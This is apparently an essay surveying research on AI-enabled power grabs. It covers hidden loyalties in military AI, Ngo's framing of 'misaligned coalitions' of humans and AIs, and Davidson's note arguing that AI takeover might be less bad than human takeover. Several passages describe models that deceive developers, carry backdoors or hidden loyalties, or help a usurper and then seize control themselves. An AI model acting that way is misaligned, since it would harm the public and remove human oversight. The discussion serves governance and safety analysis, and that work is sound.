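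Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make similar recommendations. They want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups and to check AI systems for hidden loyalties. They also want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, and they say no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Buying from several suppliers would help against one disloyal developer, but it wouldn't stop a commander whom all the systems were built to obey, which is why personal control needs a limit too.

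Measures against terrorists can make this kind of protection harder. Barak describes a trade-off between controlling AI, such as by keeping strong models for trusted users, and distributing it widely. If a government allowed only three companies and its own agencies to have the best models, terrorists would find them very hard to get, but newspapers and opposition parties would need permission to use them. Barak wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, and he opposes broad rules that leave advanced AI with a chosen few.

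### Sorting threats by the size of the actor

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo proposes a classification that puts much less emphasis on whether a human or an AI is in charge. He defines a misaligned coalition as a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Such coalitions range from terrorist groups and law-breaking companies to states. Nobody might know whether humans or AIs are in charge of a coalition, but Ngo thinks both researchers and governments can usually deal with it in the same way whoever is in charge. He groups rogue AI with concentration of power because both could leave control with a group that had no right to it.

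Biological weapons show why the size of the misuser matters. Ngo thinks military programmes have probably built most of the worst ones, although people usually discuss them as something a terrorist might make with an open-weight model. A state will have strong AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights, so publishing them might help defenders more than it helps the state. Size also matters for misaligned AI, since one running on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one running throughout a major army.

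This classification shows a weakness in the argument about defenders. Aligned AI would probably defeat a small terrorist group or a misaligned AI on one server. It might lose to an army's AI, whether that AI obeyed an ambitious general or pursued its own aim. A fair comparison would therefore be between the general's coup and one by the army's misaligned AI. For coalitions of equal size, the argument has to rely on other differences, such as whether AIs keep secrets better than people or whether models from different developers fail together.

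Ngo points out that finding a model that is waiting for a chance to deceive its developers is technically similar to finding a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes a model change its behaviour when it receives a particular input. A hidden loyalty could work the same way, so better tests for such triggers would help against both a disloyal developer and a model that had acquired dangerous aims by accident.

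Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. A usurper who has replaced soldiers and officials with AI has few people left to check what the AI does. If the AI is misaligned, it could let the usurper defeat everyone else and then take control itself. A parliament trying to prevent this would want the same inspections whether it called the result misuse or misalignment.

Ngo doesn't have a full list of coalition types. He worries that people could split into opposing camps, since those who fear small groups want to keep AI in fewer hands and those who fear large ones want to spread it more widely. His classification makes clear that the camps disagree about which coalitions are most dangerous, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

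### Which takeover would be worse

In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares how bad the two outcomes would be rather than how likely they are. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely than society can watch a person.

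The people or AIs that seize power would usually be worse than the average person or AI. A person who seizes absolute power is more likely to be vengeful or sadistic, and Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to be cruel for its own sake. An AI that seizes power has escaped its developers' control, but he thinks they might still have given it some good values. He also expects a ruling AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them too.

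Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. People know much less about the values of future AIs than about human values, so AIs that took over could be very bad. Developers may also train future models mainly on automated tasks that reward productivity, with comparatively little training in kindness and honesty. Such AIs might use the world's resources for something people would consider worthless. Davidson also acknowledges that a human ruler with complete security and plenty of everything would have less reason to mistreat people, which is why Scott Alexander is fairly relaxed about a successful coup.

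Davidson's conclusion can change which risk someone prioritizes without changing how likely they think each one is. A person who put 10% on an AI takeover and 5% on a human one would expect more harm from the human one only if it were more than twice as bad. But the fact that a human dictator might be cruel is no reason to raise the 5%. That probability depends on who controls the best AI, how far ahead it is, and whether anyone else can still resist.
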